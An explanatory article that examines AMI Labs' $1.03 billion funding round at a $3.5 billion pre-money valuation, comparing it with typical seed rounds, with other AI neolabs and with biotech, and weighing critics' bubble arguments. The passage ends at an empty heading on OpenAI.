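# Skeptical and enthusiastic reactions to AMI Labs' $3.5 billion valuation

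## What did AMI Labs raise, and what does the $3.5 billion figure mean?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs, or AMI) is an artificial intelligence company based in Paris. Yann LeCun founded it with five colleagues after twelve years at Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. On 10 March 2026 AMI, which had about a dozen employees and nothing to sell, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) from investors who valued the company at $3.5 billion, not counting the new money.

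Some commentators thought the price was inflated. Others welcomed a well-funded alternative to the technology behind ChatGPT, and many news outlets presented the deal as a European challenge to Silicon Valley. They were all reacting to a fairly small set of facts, and the central one, the $3.5 billion valuation, is easy to misread.

### What the company wants to build

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained mainly to predict what comes next in a text. After training on a vast amount of human writing, it can produce fluent language on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use LLMs.

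A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. A system can use it to plan by predicting the results of possible actions, comparing them with its goal, and choosing the best sequence. Before touching a stack of boxes, a robot with a good world model could work out that pulling the bottom one would bring the stack down. LeCun gave a similar explanation in remarks that Brown University (2026) published, adding that such systems would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, rather than mostly from text.

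LeCun has argued for years that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, no matter how large they get. AMI's research continues his work at Meta on JEPA, a design that predicts abstract representations of data instead of every pixel or word.

### From Meta to the March announcement

LeCun joined Meta in 2013 to set up its AI research lab. In June 2025, Meta put its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and put more effort into LLMs. LeCun publicly confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). He left at the end of the year, according to the Reuters report on the deal, *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion for alternative AI* (Paul and Rooprai, 2026).

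On 19 December, a month after the confirmation, Smith reported that LeCun was in talks to raise €500 million (about $586 million at the time) at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. The company had not yet launched, and LeCun had named its chief executive, the French entrepreneur Alexandre LeBrun, only the day before. Meta would not invest, but the two companies planned a partnership.

According to French Tech Journal's running record of the company, AMI Labs was incorporated in December 2025 as PengyouCo, with €10,000 of share capital, a legal formality unrelated to the company's worth. It took the AMI name in January. Journalists counted from different starting points, so in March they gave its age as one month, less than three months or four months.

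Between December and March, the sum grew 78% from AMI's initial target of €500 million. That target came from a leaked pitch deck reported by the startup news site Sifted, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn to prove the AI industry has got* (2026). LeCun told journalists that enough investors were interested for AMI to choose among them.

### Who runs it and who paid

LeCun chairs the company and remains a professor at New York University. LeBrun, who runs it day to day, sold an earlier startup, Wit.ai, to Meta in 2015 and then founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. The other four founders are:

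- Saining Xie, chief science officer, who came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Meta's laboratory
- Pascale Fung, chief research and innovation officer, formerly a senior director of AI research at Meta
- Michael Rabbat, vice president of world models, formerly a research director at Meta
- Laurent Solly, chief operating officer, formerly Meta's vice president for Europe

All six, then, had worked at Meta at some point.

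Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions co-led the round, according to AMI's *Official launch* (2026). The first four are venture capital firms with roots in France, New York, London and Munich, respectively. Bezos Expeditions invests the personal fortune of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Greycroft's co-founder Dana Settle took a seat on AMI's board.

Several strategic investors also took part. These are operating companies that invest partly for business reasons beyond the financial return. The best known are Samsung, Toyota (through its venture arm) and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies train on. Other investors included the Singapore technology group Sea, the advertising group Publicis and the French industrial group Marcel Dassault, which has interests in aviation and defense. Two state-owned investors, Singapore's Temasek and France's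 Bpifrance, also invested, as did the holding companies of some of France's richest families. The individual investors included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, entrepreneurs Mark Cuban and Xavier Niel, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

The full investor list in French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer* has 71 entries: 11 corporate and institutional investors, 22 venture firms and 38 individuals. It counts Bezos and his investment vehicle separately, and some of the individuals are partners at funds also on the list. It also lists LeCun and Fung as advisers to one of the funds, Alpha Intelligence Capital, so at least one investor had ties to the company's team before investing.

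In its announcement, AMI did not disclose how much any investor put in. Nvidia's involvement made headlines, but its investment could have been very large or very small.

### What the money bought in March 2026

AMI Labs had "about a dozen employees", according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*. The New York Times put the number at 12, in a story that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. They were spread over Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. LeCun told the news agency AFP that he planned to hire another 20 to 30 people "in the very short term". The Next Web wrote that the company had no product, no revenue and no near-term prospect of either.

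In AFP's *French AI startup AMI announces $1 bn raised in funding*, LeCun said AMI would spend its first year on research and development and could begin discussions with corporate partners within six to twelve months. (The Next Web, citing the same interview, put those discussions at one to two years, but AFP's own figure is safer.) Within three to five years, he said, AMI would produce "fairly universal intelligent systems", usable for almost any task that needs an intelligent machine, from driving to robotics. LeBrun described the company to the Times as something close to a research laboratory, which would try out untested ideas and eventually move into products.

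Some commercial uses might come sooner. LeCun told Paul and Rooprai that the first customers would be organizations that run complex systems, such as manufacturers, carmakers, aerospace companies and drug companies. He was also talking to Meta about using the technology in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which he called "probably one of the shorter term potential applications". Nabla, LeBrun's previous company, was to get first access for medical software. LeCun told Wired that AMI would release its first models "quickly", though a research lab can release a model before it has a product customers would pay for.

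The forecasting firm FutureSearch later wrote that LeCun had indicated there might be no product for about five years. This account is second-hand but consistent with the longest timeline he gave AFP. None of the published March interviews with AFP, Reuters and the Times gave a date for first revenue. So investors were paying for six founders, a handful of staff and a research program, understanding that any commercial return was years off.

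### Working out the valuation

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and it usually brings in a few million dollars. A unicorn is a private company valued at $1 billion or more. AMI became one in its first round, whereas most unicorns reach that valuation after several.

The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of a company before the new investment is added, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the investment. For AMI the sum is short:

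$3.50 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

$1.03 billion ÷ $4.53 billion ≈ 22.7%

The new investors therefore hold about 22.7% of the company, if all of their money bought newly issued shares. If some of it had bought the founders' shares instead, the company would have received less cash, the post-money figure would be lower, and the investors' percentage would be somewhat higher.

The company had 1,000,000 shares in December 2025, according to French Tech Journal. If it still had that many in March, a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion would make each share worth $3,500, and $1.03 billion would buy about 294,000 new ones, bringing the total to about 1,294,000. A founder who held 100,000 shares before the deal would still hold 100,000 after it, but their stake would fall from 10% to about 7.7%, which is called dilution. The founder would be no poorer on paper, because the company would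 also have the new $1.03 billion in the bank.

Of the $4.53 billion, $1.03 billion is the cash the investors put in. People dispute the other $3.5 billion, which is the value the investors agreed to place on the people, their ideas and their prospects.

Several news reports blurred the difference between AMI's value before and after the new investment. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) described AMI as "now valued at $3.5 billion", which reads as the value after the deal. DT Next reported that the round valued the company at $3.5 billion but did not mention whether that included the new money. Oreskovic wrote "now valued at $3.5 billion pre-money", in which "now" suggests the value after the deal but "pre-money" means the value before it.

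The evidence that $3.5 billion is the pre-money figure is strong, although AMI's own announcement gives no valuation. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), a press release from the group behind one of the five lead investors, gives a pre-money valuation of "$3.50B USD (~€3B)". Gide, a law firm that advised several of the investors, also gives the figure as pre-money, as do Reuters and AFP. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gives the valuation as $3.5 billion, "not including dollars raised".

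The two readings lead to quite different deals:

| | $3.5 billion as pre-money (correct) | $3.5 billion as post-money (mistaken) |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the investment | $3.50 billion | $2.47 billion |
| Value after the investment | $4.53 billion | $3.50 billion |
| New investors' share | 22.7% | 29.4% |

Mistaking $3.5 billion for the value after the deal makes the price investors paid per share look about 30% lower than it was. Skeptics who made that mistake understated their own case. Comparing AMI's pre-money figure with another startup's post-money figure also makes AMI look about a billion dollars cheaper than it was.

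The valuation discussed in December is ambiguous in the same way, because Smith did not specify whether LeCun was seeking $3.5 billion pre-money or post-money. If that figure was also pre-money, AMI met the extra demand by selling a larger stake at the same valuation. €500 million would have bought about 14% of the company, and €890 million bought nearly 23%. If it was post-money, the company's value before investment was about $2.9 billion in December and rose by a fifth in under three months.

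### What kind of price this is

Investors paid $1.03 billion for a minority stake in AMI, and the $3.5 billion figure comes from applying the price of their shares to everyone else's. On a stock exchange, people who think a company is overpriced can push the price down by selling its shares or betting against them. A private round has no such mechanism. An investor who thought AMI was worth $500 million just didn't take part, and that opinion didn't affect the valuation.

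AMI's shares may also carry different rights. Startup investors often negotiate special rights, most commonly a liquidation preference, which lets them take their money back before other shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company. Suppose AMI's investors have the ordinary version of this right, and another company buys AMI for $1.5 billion, a third of its post-money valuation. A 22.7% share of the proceeds would be worth about $340 million. The investors would instead recover their full $1.03 billion investment, leaving about $470 million for the holders of the other 77.3%.

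An investor with that protection can justify a higher price than one without it. The headline figure would then overstate the value of the founders' unprotected shares, possibly by a lot.

It is not publicly known whether AMI's investors have such protection. The only published detail about its shares concerns voting rights and predates the round. According to French Tech Journal, the company's articles of association, as updated in December 2025, divided its shares into ordinary shares and preference shares with ten times the voting rights. If that structure survived the deal, the investors' 22.7% of the shares could carry much less than 22.7% of the votes. For instance, if 200,000 of the original million shares had ten votes each and all other shares, including the new ones, had one, the investors would have under 10% of the votes. French Tech Journal does not give the actual split or identify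 who holds the ten-vote shares.

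## How unusual were the size and price of the round?

AMI's round was well over 200 times the size of a typical seed round, and its valuation was about 190 times the typical one. But the deal was close to ordinary for a new AI lab led by a famous researcher, and investors valued AMI lower than the two labs it most resembled. Critics who call the valuation inflated might be right, but their criticism would apply to this whole class of companies.

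### Next to an ordinary seed round

Much of the public data on seed rounds comes from Carta, which keeps ownership records for more than 50,000 companies, most of them backed by venture capital. In *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*, Peter Walker (2026), who runs Carta's data team, took 1,346 seed rounds that US startups had raised over twelve months and plotted each sector's median round size against its median post-money valuation. A median is the middle value in a list, so one billion-dollar deal hardly changes it. AI was far from every other sector on the plot. Walker linked the extreme prices to a narrow set of startups, those building advanced programming tools or new foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

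Typical seed-stage valuations are far below AMI Labs' $3.5 billion. The median seed-stage company had a post-money valuation of $24 million in the last quarter of 2025, a record, up from $18 million a year earlier (Dowd, 2026, *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*). The median for AI startups was about the same, at $25 million (Walker, 2026, *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B*), though that figure covers only software companies and a slightly different period.

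*The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money* (Walker, 2026) put the valuation threshold for the most expensive 5% of seed rounds at $174 million in April 2026, up from $62 million a year before. *Top Seed Valuations Hit Record Highs in Q2 2026* (Walker, 2026) reported that the threshold had passed $200 million by the second quarter, a rise of 177% in a year. In the boom of 2020 to 2021, the threshold rose 92%. AMI's valuation was still 20 to 26 times the April threshold, depending on whether Walker's figure is pre-money or post-money.

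*Seed Funding Statistics* (Bonenkamp, 2026) gives the median amount raised in 2025 as $4.0 million. That figure comes from someone else's summary of Carta's data, but Walker's numbers for AI startups suggest a similar amount. Those startups sold a median 18% of the company, and 18% of $25 million is $4.5 million. Carta's competitor PitchBook (2026) put the median pre-money valuation at $18.4 million.

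| | Typical seed round | AMI | AMI as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $4.0–4.5 million | $1.03 billion | about 230–260 |
| Pre-money valuation | $18.4 million | $3.5 billion | about 190 |
| Post-money valuation | $24 million | $4.53 billion | about 190 |
| Share of company sold | 18–20% | 22.7% | 1.1–1.3 |

AMI is not in Carta's sample. *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026), a report by the law firm Fenwick built on the same records, counts only US corporations raising money in dollars. Walker's *2025 Seed Fundraising Market AI and Semiconductors Lead* (2026) counts only rounds that set a share price and rounds of $2 million to $6 million using SAFEs, which are contracts that give investors shares later. These limits matter little because AMI is at 190 times the benchmark, and would still be at 95 times if the benchmark were twice as high.

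The last row of the table differs from the rest because it shows that AMI sold a nearly normal share of itself. Andy Triedman of the venture firm Theory Ventures told Dowd that "the fixed dilution is really what's driving up the prices" of seed rounds. Founders still sell about a fifth of the company, he said, so valuations have to grow as rounds do. A company that raised $1.03 billion by selling exactly 20% would have a post-money valuation of $5.15 billion, which is higher than AMI's.

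The explanation fits AMI only roughly, because the share of the company on sale grew along with the round after December. But it shifts the question from the valuation to the size of the round. Once investors had accepted that a dozen people needed a billion dollars, the valuation almost had to be in the billions, unless the founders were willing to give up most of the company.

### Why "seed" is a poor word for it

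Billion-dollar seed rounds drew criticism before AMI existed. In April 2025, Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, was reportedly seeking $2 billion for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*, called "$2 billion seed round" an oxymoron like "jumbo shrimp". The largest seed deal of 2015 had been $50 million, and the largest to close in 2025 by that point was $200 million.

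Garfinkle also objected that a company that starts so big has to become enormous to satisfy its investors. Someone who invests at the median post-money valuation of $24 million makes ten times their money if the company reaches $240 million. For the same return, AMI's investors would need it to reach about $45 billion, or more if later rounds dilute them. As a warning, Garfinkle cited Quibi, a video service that raised over $1 billion before launching and then failed. One failed entertainment company is weak evidence about AI labs, and Garfinkle acknowledged that Murati had a chance of building something that lasts.

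By January 2026, large funding rounds were no longer shocking. A new lab called Humans& had just raised a $480 million seed round, and deals of $100 million or more made up over 40% of the money going into seed and Series A rounds (Series A is usually the next round after seed). Garfinkle (2026), in *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*, admitted to being "completely numb" to AI funding numbers and worried that only a crash could still feel shocking. AMI announced its round less than six weeks later. According to a Crunchbase count that CryptoRank republished, it was the largest of at least 12 seed rounds of $100 million or more in six months.

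The word "seed" is misleading here because the money does a different job. An ordinary seed round pays for a cheap test. With a few million dollars, a software startup can build a product, and within months investors can use its usage and sales figures to decide whether to put in more. The Silicon Valley venture firm Leonis Capital drew this contrast in a report that appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool"). Biotechnology is slower and far more expensive, but its investors also pay in steps, repricing the company after laboratory work, after each phase of clinical trials and after approval. Leonis found no equivalent series of checkpoints for neolabs, a common name for startups founded by researchers to pursue technical breakthroughs first and products later.

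The right to stop funding a project early is worth a lot to investors. If a hypothetical project costs $1 billion and fails nine times in ten, investors who pay everything at the start lose an average of $900 million per attempt on failures. If the first $50 million instead buys a test that exposes six of those nine failures, the chance of success stays the same, but the average loss drops to $330 million (a 60% chance of losing $50 million plus a 30% chance of losing the full $1 billion).

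AMI's $1.03 billion is meant to fund years of work. Spread evenly over five years, the upper end of LeCun's timetable, it comes to $206 million a year, a rate that would use up a typical $4.5 million seed round in eight days.

A lab might not be able to start small for two reasons. First, computing usually takes well over half of a neolab's spending, according to Radical Ventures, a venture firm that backs several of them, and guaranteed access to it for several years is now scarce. A lab with $5 million can't negotiate that access. Second, the cheap test may already have happened. LeCun and several of AMI's founders had worked on world models at Meta, so Meta arguably paid for the seed stage. AMI's investors came in at the next one, when they could look at research results but not sales figures.

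In these cases, "seed" means little more than that the round came first. Fenwick's report classifies rounds by the name that companies give the shares in their incorporation papers. The name is still used for large rounds. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, who had left Google to found a lab called Discovery Loop, announced $1.2 billion in funding for a team of 43. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists LeCun among the individual investors.

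### Next to the labs most like it

The obvious comparisons for AMI's round are those of Thinking Machines Lab and World Labs. Like AMI, Thinking Machines Lab was a new company with no product, built around people who had left a leading lab. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on computer vision, founded World Labs to build world models, which AMI is also developing. World Labs' models generate three-dimensional scenes, while AMI's are meant to predict abstract representations.

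| | AMI Labs | Thinking Machines Lab | World Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal announced | March 2026 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amount | $1.03 billion | about $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Valuation | $3.5 billion pre-money; $4.53 billion post-money | $10 billion pre-money; $12 billion post-money | about $5 billion in reported talks; pre-money or post-money unclear |
| Age | about three months | about five months | founded in 2024 |
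| Product | none | none | Marble, which makes 3D worlds from text, images or video |
| Share sold | 22.7% | about 17% | 17–20%, if the $5 billion is right |

Thinking Machines' round was the largest seed round on record, according to Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*. Most headlines, including DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*, gave the company's valuation as $12 billion, which includes the new money. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gave the valuation without it. Excluding the new money from both rounds, investors valued Thinking Machines at nearly three times as much as AMI, when neither company had anything to sell.

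World Labs' valuation is harder to establish because the company didn't disclose it. The $5 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg report about talks in January, and *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (Singh, 2026) repeated it. When AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion that September, news summaries collected by Toolradar still gave $5 billion for the February round, without specifying whether that was pre-money or post-money. World Labs was worth $4 billion before the round if the figure was post-money, and $5 billion if it was pre-money. AMI's valuation was lower in either case, as it should have been, because World Labs had already raised $230 million and had a product, Marble, which World Labs (2026) describes as its first, while AMI had neither.

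The wider group of companies looks similar to these three. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 within months of its launch. Excluding the biggest labs, Radical Ventures counted 13 model developers in North America and Europe that had raised at least $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025. Eight were neolabs, including AMI and London's Ineffable Intelligence. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist critical of such prices, listed twelve labs in a table.

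However, Radical counted more than 40 neolabs, so roughly four in five had not raised a billion dollars in a single round. AMI's price was normal only among the labs with the best-known founders, which are the ones people compare it with.

### Why prices at the top rose

Walker and Neville (2026) reported in *Data Minute* that the seed funding recorded by Carta fell from $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. AMI's round equals more than a quarter of the 2026 total, though late entries will probably raise that total somewhat.

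Investors were concentrating their money. Lindsey Mignano, a lawyer who advises them, told Dowd that a fund that once wrote three seed checks of $3 million now writes one of $9 million. When several funds choose the same startup, they bid against each other. Triedman said that investors thought some current startups could end up worth trillions of dollars, and that AI tools were helping young companies earn revenue faster. AMI had no revenue, so the second reason can't explain its price. Triedman also conceded that many prices were "irrational or hard to justify".

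Competition for researchers pushes prices up in two ways. Labs need larger rounds to pay them, and if dilution stays around 20%, a larger round means a higher valuation. Investors also compete for the few researchers whose names attract everyone else. Walker, writing about Series A rounds, suggested that the largest funds may be fighting over "a small set of legible, highly pedigreed" founders. Leonis, in the version that 新浪科技 published, compared the pricing of neolabs to an auction of people leaving big technology companies.

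Walker was mostly pessimistic about the expensive end of the seed market. In April he called it "a good way to lose a bunch of money". A month later, in the Investing in Startups podcast episode *Hot Seed Deals, Quitting, and Liquidity with Peter Walker of Carta* (2026), he argued that the most expensive deals may be more rational than they look if an investor's aim is to own part of the very few companies that become huge. The two positions are compatible, because most of these investments can fail while a fund that happens to hold the one success does very well.

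The auction comparison also weakens the best defense of AMI's price, which is that similar labs cost more. Leonis found that investors' enthusiasm for one round could become grounds for a higher price in the next. The buyers were also not independent of each other, since Nvidia invested in all three companies in the table and Sea invested in both AMI and World Labs. If Thinking Machines was overpriced at $10 billion, AMI could be overpriced too, even at a much lower valuation.

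## Why did critics object to billion-dollar valuations before a product?

The first objections to AMI's valuation came in December 2025, while LeCun was still in talks with investors. Smith wrote in Fortune that the "spectacular valuation for a pre-revenue startup" had added to worries about an AI investment bubble. Smith thought the fundraising could show whether even the most respected people in the field could get very high valuations without any evidence of sales.

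In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings justify, often because they expect to resell it for even more. But a market can be in a bubble without every company in it being overpriced. Smith mentioned warnings from unnamed industry leaders about AI in general, but quoted nobody who thought LeCun's company was overpriced. The article's figures for two other companies are more useful. Investors valued Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, at $4 billion, and Quantexa, a British company that makes data analysis software, at $2.6 billion. Both had paying customers, while AMI was seeking a valuation between theirs before it had launched.

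### Most critics were writing about other companies

A detailed case against AMI's price specifically is hard to find. Critics mostly attacked neolabs as a class, and much of their criticism predates AMI's round. Only some of their arguments apply to AMI.

In 2025, Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times complained that "pre-plan companies" had become the new fashion, in a passage about Thinking Machines Lab that the technology site Future Nexus quoted. Investors had given Mira Murati $2 billion although she had disclosed no product, finances or business strategy. They had also accepted having no control over the company, where Murati's board vote outweighed all the others combined. AMI also had no product, and its investors may have little say if the deal preserved its ten-vote shares. But AMI did have a rough plan, since LeCun had described his research program in public for years and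 in March named the industries he hoped to sell to.

Prices were also rising for companies that did have sales. A senior venture capitalist told the Financial Times that startups with about $5 million in annual recurring revenue were seeking valuations above $500 million, according to IEEE ComSoc's *FT: Scale of AI private company valuations dwarfs dot-com boom* (2025). He said they would have got $250 million to $300 million even in the 2021 boom. At the new ratio of 100 to 1, a company worth $3.5 billion would have $35 million in annual revenue, and AMI had none. He complained more broadly that investors were treating every company as the rare exception, when most venture investments lose money and one or two pay for the rest.

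Two attacks on neolabs appeared on 28 January 2026. In one of them, *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*, Low (2026) compared neolabs to "dotcom sock puppets", after the mascot of Pets.com, an online shop that closed in 2000, nine months after listing on the stock market. Low also mocked the idea that researchers in their early 20s would solve AI's hardest problems, but that description fits AMI Labs poorly because its founder was 65. Low conceded that the neolabs might turn out to be right.

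The other piece, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (2026), raised more practical objections. Several labs with similar experts could end up competing for the same market, and customers might not want the result even if the research worked. Both objections apply to AMI because World Labs was already selling a world model, and when LeCun described his future customers in March, he listed industries but no orders.

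Staff can also leave. *AI Is Going Back to the Lab* pointed out that large technology companies were offering some AI researchers more than $100 million, and that well-known people had already left new labs to return to them. Resignations could do more damage here than at most companies, because when investors have paid billions for a dozen people, losing a few could remove a good part of what they bought.

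The criticism that most directly involved AMI came in September 2026 from the Chinese startup database IT Juzi. Its article *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* ("A hundred days after leaving big tech, they became unicorns") listed AMI among at least nine AI companies that had passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of being founded. Only one of the nine was profitable, a robot-hand maker called AGILINK that had delivered 8,000 hands. Nearly all the others had nothing to sell, so investors' due diligence consisted mostly of reading the founders' résumés. The article cited AMI's first year of pure research as an example of a company being valued before it had proven itself, and warned that such valuations could fall sharply if a technical approach failed or a product was late.

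That warning is correct, but it would apply at almost any valuation, since a company worth $500 million would also lose most of its value if its technology failed. None of these critics estimated what valuation would have been reasonable for AMI.

### Etzioni's virgin unicorns

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle for over nine years, made the most developed argument. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, published by the Seattle news site GeekWire on 24 May 2026, he examined twelve AI labs that were "valued above a billion dollars, but innocent of product or revenue". He wrote that together they were worth more than Ford and General Motors.

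Etzioni's table gives the twelve neolabs a combined valuation of about $127 billion and total funding of about $30 billion. It lists AMI with LeCun and LeBrun as founders, a $3.5 billion valuation, $1.03 billion raised and "None" under product. Leonis Capital, in a report that 新浪科技 published in Chinese, counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, so Etzioni's twelve had raised roughly a third of the money.

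One of the table's two flaws makes AMI look cheaper than it was. AMI's figure leaves out the new investment, but Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) shows that the $5.1 billion for London's Ineffable Intelligence includes it. With the new investment, AMI's figure would be $4.53 billion, above Ricursive Intelligence's $4 billion in the table and probably above Humans&, at $4.48 billion. The correction adds less than 1% to the total for all twelve.

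The other flaw is the claim that none of the labs sold anything. In a footnote, Etzioni acknowledged two releases: Tinker, a tool from Thinking Machines for adapting AI models, and World Labs' Marble. He dismissed both as limited releases that fell short of commercial products. But World Labs had been selling monthly subscriptions to Marble since November 2025. Small sales don't justify a valuation of several billion dollars, but they do contradict the claim that the lab sold nothing. Etzioni's entry for AMI was correct, since AMI had no sales.

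Etzioni is an investor as well as a scientist. According to Madrona's profile, he has been a venture partner at the Seattle firm since 2000, and he is technical director of an incubator for new AI companies. It's hard to guess which way this might bias him, because expensive labs compete with Madrona's companies for money and researchers, but enthusiasm for AI raises the value of any AI startups Madrona owns.

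### Four patterns, and how well AMI fits them

Etzioni listed four things the labs tend to share: founders with outstanding credentials, an investment from Nvidia, many other investors, and a belief that the next big advance will come from something other than larger LLMs. AMI has all four, though they aren't equally worrying.

The credentials are real evidence, and at this stage they are most of the evidence, but they are limited evidence that AMI can succeed as a business. LeCun won the Turing Award for research on neural networks, much of it from the 1980s and 1990s. That shows he can be right about a technical idea for a long time while others doubt him, but not that he can build a profitable company. LeBrun sold two startups before founding a third, Nabla, which gives AMI more business experience than a lab made up only of researchers, but none of the three was close to the size that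 AMI would have to reach.

Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence that a valuation is right than it looks, because Nvidia can profit even if the shares become worthless. If it invests $50 million in a lab that then spends $300 million on Nvidia's chips, those sales bring in $210 million before other costs, at Nvidia's gross margin of about 70%. The gain is smaller when chips are scarce, since Nvidia could have sold the same ones to somebody else. Nvidia also invests widely. It appears in the rows for Humans&, Ricursive and AMI in Etzioni's table, and it backed four of IT Juzi's nine companies.

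A long investor list can mean that many people examined the deal and liked it, or that each relied on the others to examine it. Dividing $1.03 billion by the 71 entries on French Tech Journal's list gives an average of about $14.5 million. The actual amounts are undisclosed and must vary enormously, but for a billionaire or a large industrial group, a check of that size is a cheap way to stay close to an interesting technology. It is weak evidence that the investor would have paid $3.5 billion for the whole company. The five lead investors had more reason to study the price, although AMI hasn't disclosed how much each of them invested.

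The last pattern, a thesis about what comes after LLMs, is suspicious when founders adopt it to raise money. An investor can't easily disprove a claim about the next decade, and a new company that makes one has an excuse not to compete with OpenAI today. LeCun doesn't fit this description very well. He published a long plan for AI based on world models in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when he worked at Meta and had no startup to promote. He could still be wrong. Labs that bet on different successors to LLMs can't all have found the main one, so the more such labs there are, the less an investor should trust any single theory.

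### Magic Leap, Quibi and Inflection

Etzioni cites three companies as warnings, each of which raised over a billion dollars and disappointed. They failed in quite different ways, and one resembles AMI much more closely than the others.

Garfinkle had also used Quibi as a warning. The video service launched in April 2020 and announced its closure that October. It spent most of its $1.75 billion on short programs for phones, which the public didn't want. Its success didn't depend on a technical breakthrough, so its failure has little bearing on a research lab.

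Magic Leap is a better comparison. The company promised glasses that would mix digital images with the real world, and investors including Google put in $542 million in 2014 based on private demonstrations. By the time its first headset went on sale in 2018, for $2,295, it had raised more than $2 billion. Few sold, and when the company raised money again in 2021, it was valued at about $2 billion, roughly a third of its peak. For four years, each funding round had looked like progress, though customers had nothing to buy. AMI could follow the same course. However, Magic Leap was secretive, while outside researchers can read and test much of the JEPA work that AMI's founders did at Meta.

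The third example, Inflection AI, is uncomfortably similar to AMI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with two partners. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion from investors including Nvidia and Eric Schmidt, who both later invested in AMI. Nine months after that round, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a license to its technology.

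Inflection had a product, a chatbot called Pi, but that did not save it. Its investors reportedly got their money back with a small profit. A lab's collapse therefore need not be a total loss, because if a dozen famous researchers fail to build a company, a larger one may still pay to employ them. But a moderately good outcome that returns 1.1 times the investment is a bad result for investors who accept a high chance of failure in the hope of making ten times their money. The rescue also depends on a rich buyer wanting those researchers at that moment, and in a crash there might be none.

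None of this shows how likely failure is. Etzioni chose three companies that went wrong, and an admirer of neolabs could just as easily choose three that succeeded. Estimating how often companies without products repay their investors would require looking at a complete group of them, including the forgotten ones.

### The biotech comparison

Drug companies routinely spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars before they have anything to sell, and investors value them anyway. Researchers at Bentley University in Massachusetts took 319 biotech companies that listed on the stock market between 1997 and 2016 and paired each with a company from another industry that listed at about the same time. The biotech companies had little revenue and large research costs. In both groups, most companies lost value after listing and a minority multiplied in value. The total growth in shareholder value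 was similar.

So a company isn't a bad investment just because it has no product. This seriously weakens the critics' simplest argument, that a missing product proves a bubble. But the study doesn't show that AMI's price was reasonable. The companies it covered sold shares on public markets, where people who thought a price was too high could sell or bet against it. An investor could also buy dozens of them, and the results cover hundreds of attempts, while only a handful of labs have prices like AMI's.

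Biotech investors also know much more about their chances. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval, and the success rates for each trial phase and type of disease are based on thousands of earlier drugs. Nobody has a comparable record for new approaches to AI, so an investor who gives LeCun a 10% chance of success is relying on a judgment about LeCun rather than on past success rates.

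Biotech investors can also limit their losses by paying in steps, even within a single funding round. A venture fund might promise $100 million but hand over $30 million at first and the rest only if a safety trial succeeds. AMI's investors could in principle have done the same, for instance by paying for the year of research LeCun had described and releasing the rest once a robot using AMI's model could do unfamiliar tasks at an agreed success rate. They may have done so, since investors often keep such terms private.

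The condition is hard to write. Drug companies must declare a trial's endpoints in advance, and a regulator checks the results. A lab paid for passing a particular test will work toward that test, whether or not passing it leads to anything people would buy. A founder with offers from several investors can also take the money that comes without conditions, and LeCun had more offers than he needed.

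Leonis saw one advantage AI labs have over drug companies. A lab that makes a real breakthrough in foundation models can reach paying customers within months, because it can sell access over the internet and needs no factory or clinical trial. This is true of chatbots but less clearly true of AMI, whose intended customers include carmakers and aerospace companies, which test new technology for years before relying on it. Smith reported that Nabla, due to get AMI's models first, wanted to use them in health care systems that could be certified by the US Food and Drug Administration, which also regulates biotech companies.

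Patents are another difference. A successful drug company can usually stop others from selling its drug for years. Meta has already published the main JEPA papers and much of the code, so if the approach works, AMI's competitors can build on the same work.

### The case of OpenAI

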